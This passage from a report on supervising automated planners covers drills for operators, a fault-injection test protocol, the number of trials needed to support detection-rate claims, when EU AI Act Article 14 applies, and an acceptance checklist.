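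Varied practice seems to help people handle unexpected problems. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues taught two groups of ten pilots to handle the same control problems. One group practised them in a predictable order, and the other in unpredictable and varied situations. In a later surprise test, the second group was quicker to recognise the problem and apply what it had learned. The study was small and tested pilots flying a faulty aircraft. It supports varied drills, but it doesn't show that they help people notice when a planner has stopped updating.

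A drill for a ship's officer in a bridge simulator could run as follows:

1. The instructor starts a normal watch and gives no hint that anything will go wrong.
2. After a random interval, the displayed position starts to drift by half a knot. The display stays smooth and no alarm sounds.
3. The simulated radar, lights and buoys continue to show the ship's true position.
4. The officer has to find the disagreement, work out which source is wrong, change to a good source and confirm the new position independently.
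5. Afterwards, the instructor shows the officer the earliest evidence and asks how they interpreted it at the time.

Many drills should contain no fault, or trainees will learn to expect one in every drill. In others, the planner should be right and a person should give the wrong advice, as the controller did before the Überlingen mid-air collision. Trainees who practise only overriding a planner will probably override it too often.

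Remote assistants need a different version. Waymo retests its assistants every six months and trains them on recordings of real events. May Mobility, another company that replied to Markey, turns badly handled sessions into simulations. According to the letters, this training prepares staff to answer queries from a car. It would be useful to add an exercise in which the car proposes a plausible but wrong plan with high confidence, and only one camera view shows the evidence against it.

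### A test protocol

Drills train people, and tests measure how well people and the planner work together. The four faults below cover several of the ways planners have misled their operators.

| Fault | How to create it | Evidence the operator could find | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen input | Keep sending the last value with new timestamps | An independent reading moves away from the planner's | Stop using that input |
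| Corrupted status flag | Send invalid data marked as valid | The data disagree with an independent source | Treat the data as invalid despite the flag |
| Delayed solver | Hold back each new plan for a set time | The plan refers to events that are already over | Simplify the problem or stop acting on old plans |
| Maintenance mode left on | Turn off automatic updates before the shift starts | No new solution appears after a full cycle | Restore the mode and watch one complete cycle |

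Testers should run these in a simulator, or on a copy of the planner that can't control anything real. They should measure four things:

- **Time to detection** runs from the moment when the operator could first have found the evidence, which may be well after the fault began.
- A missed override is a fault that the operator doesn't correct before a deadline. The testers set the deadline beforehand, based on when harm would occur.
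- A needless override is one made while the planner was working properly. Testers can count these only if they include sessions without faults.
- Time to a safe state ends when the vehicle or process is stable. Pressing the override button is not enough.

Average detection times, like average takeover times, leave out the people who never respond, so a report should also give the share of faults that operators found before the deadline.

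No more than about one session in ten should contain a fault, because frequent faults keep operators unusually alert. Airports use a similar method with security staff, inserting artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A company could likewise add a fictitious flight to a scheduling program's screen, as long as the software removes it before anyone acts on it.

### How many trials a claim needs

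Suppose a manufacturer claims that operators detect at least 95% of frozen inputs. A test with 59 successful detections in a row would support the claim at 95% confidence. Operators with a true detection rate of exactly 95% would achieve this 4.8% of the time (0.95^59), and operators with a lower rate would achieve it less often. A run of 58 would not be enough, because its probability at a 95% detection rate is 5.1%.

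Showing with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90% takes 29 trials without a miss, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299. Ten successes in ten trials show only that the rate is at least about 74%.

The 59-trial test can also reject good systems. Operators who detect 99% of faults still have a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59 trials. A longer test that allows one or two misses is fairer and gives the same level of assurance.

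| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

Testers must choose how many trials to run and how many misses to allow before they start. If they run 59 trials and extend the test to 93 after seeing one miss, the chance of passing a system that only just reaches 95% is higher than 5%.

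The calculation assumes independent trials that all test the same thing. Success with frozen inputs is not evidence of success with corrupted flags, so testing all four faults at this standard takes 4 × 59 = 236 trials. If one officer succeeds 59 times, the result applies only to that officer. To support a claim about operators in general, each trial should involve a different person, ideally one who has not encountered the fault before. If one session in ten contains a fault, testing a single fault type then takes 590 sessions.

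Few organisations will do that for every fault. They can still run fewer trials and state the lower rate that the results support.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a rule on human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

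- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The article doesn't set a detection rate, a response time or a number of systems per person. A stop button is easy to inspect, but a person's ability to notice anomalies can only be checked with a test.

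Article 14 does not yet apply. The general start date for high-risk systems was August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the first two groups below.

| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services | From December 2, 2027 |
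| High-risk systems built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
| Systems in cars, marine equipment, trains and civil aircraft | Not directly |

Under the European Union's amending law, the third group is mostly subject to the separate laws for each sector. Corresponding requirements are to be added to those laws "in due course", with no date given. A European robotaxi or ship's autopilot therefore won't have to meet Article 14 itself in 2027 or 2028, though its makers can expect similar rules eventually. A planner that helps run an electricity network might fall into the first group if it counts as both an AI system and a safety component.

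### Acceptance checklist

An assessor should be able to find evidence for each of these points before accepting a planner for supervised use:

1. The organisation has measured how often planners ask for help and how long answers take, and has enough staff for an ordinary busy day.
2. It has also calculated what happens if most planners in one area ask at once. A set waiting time triggers a reduction in the number running, and someone on duty has the authority to order it.
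3. A planner that gets no answer reaches a safe state without blocking other planners or emergency crews.
4. A person or an independent monitor checks planners that haven't asked for help.
5. Emergency services can reach someone who can move or stop the planner, even during a surge.
6. Operators regularly practise working out the situation without the planner's estimate, and have completed drills in which no alarm sounded.
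7. Testers tried each type of fault separately, mixed in sessions without faults, and set the deadlines and permitted misses in advance.
8. The number of trials supports the claimed detection rate, and the report includes every miss.
9. Operators reached a safe state before harm would have occurred, and the rate of needless overrides is low enough for the work.
10. The organisation repeats the relevant tests after a major change to the software, the displays, the staffing or the number of planners in service.
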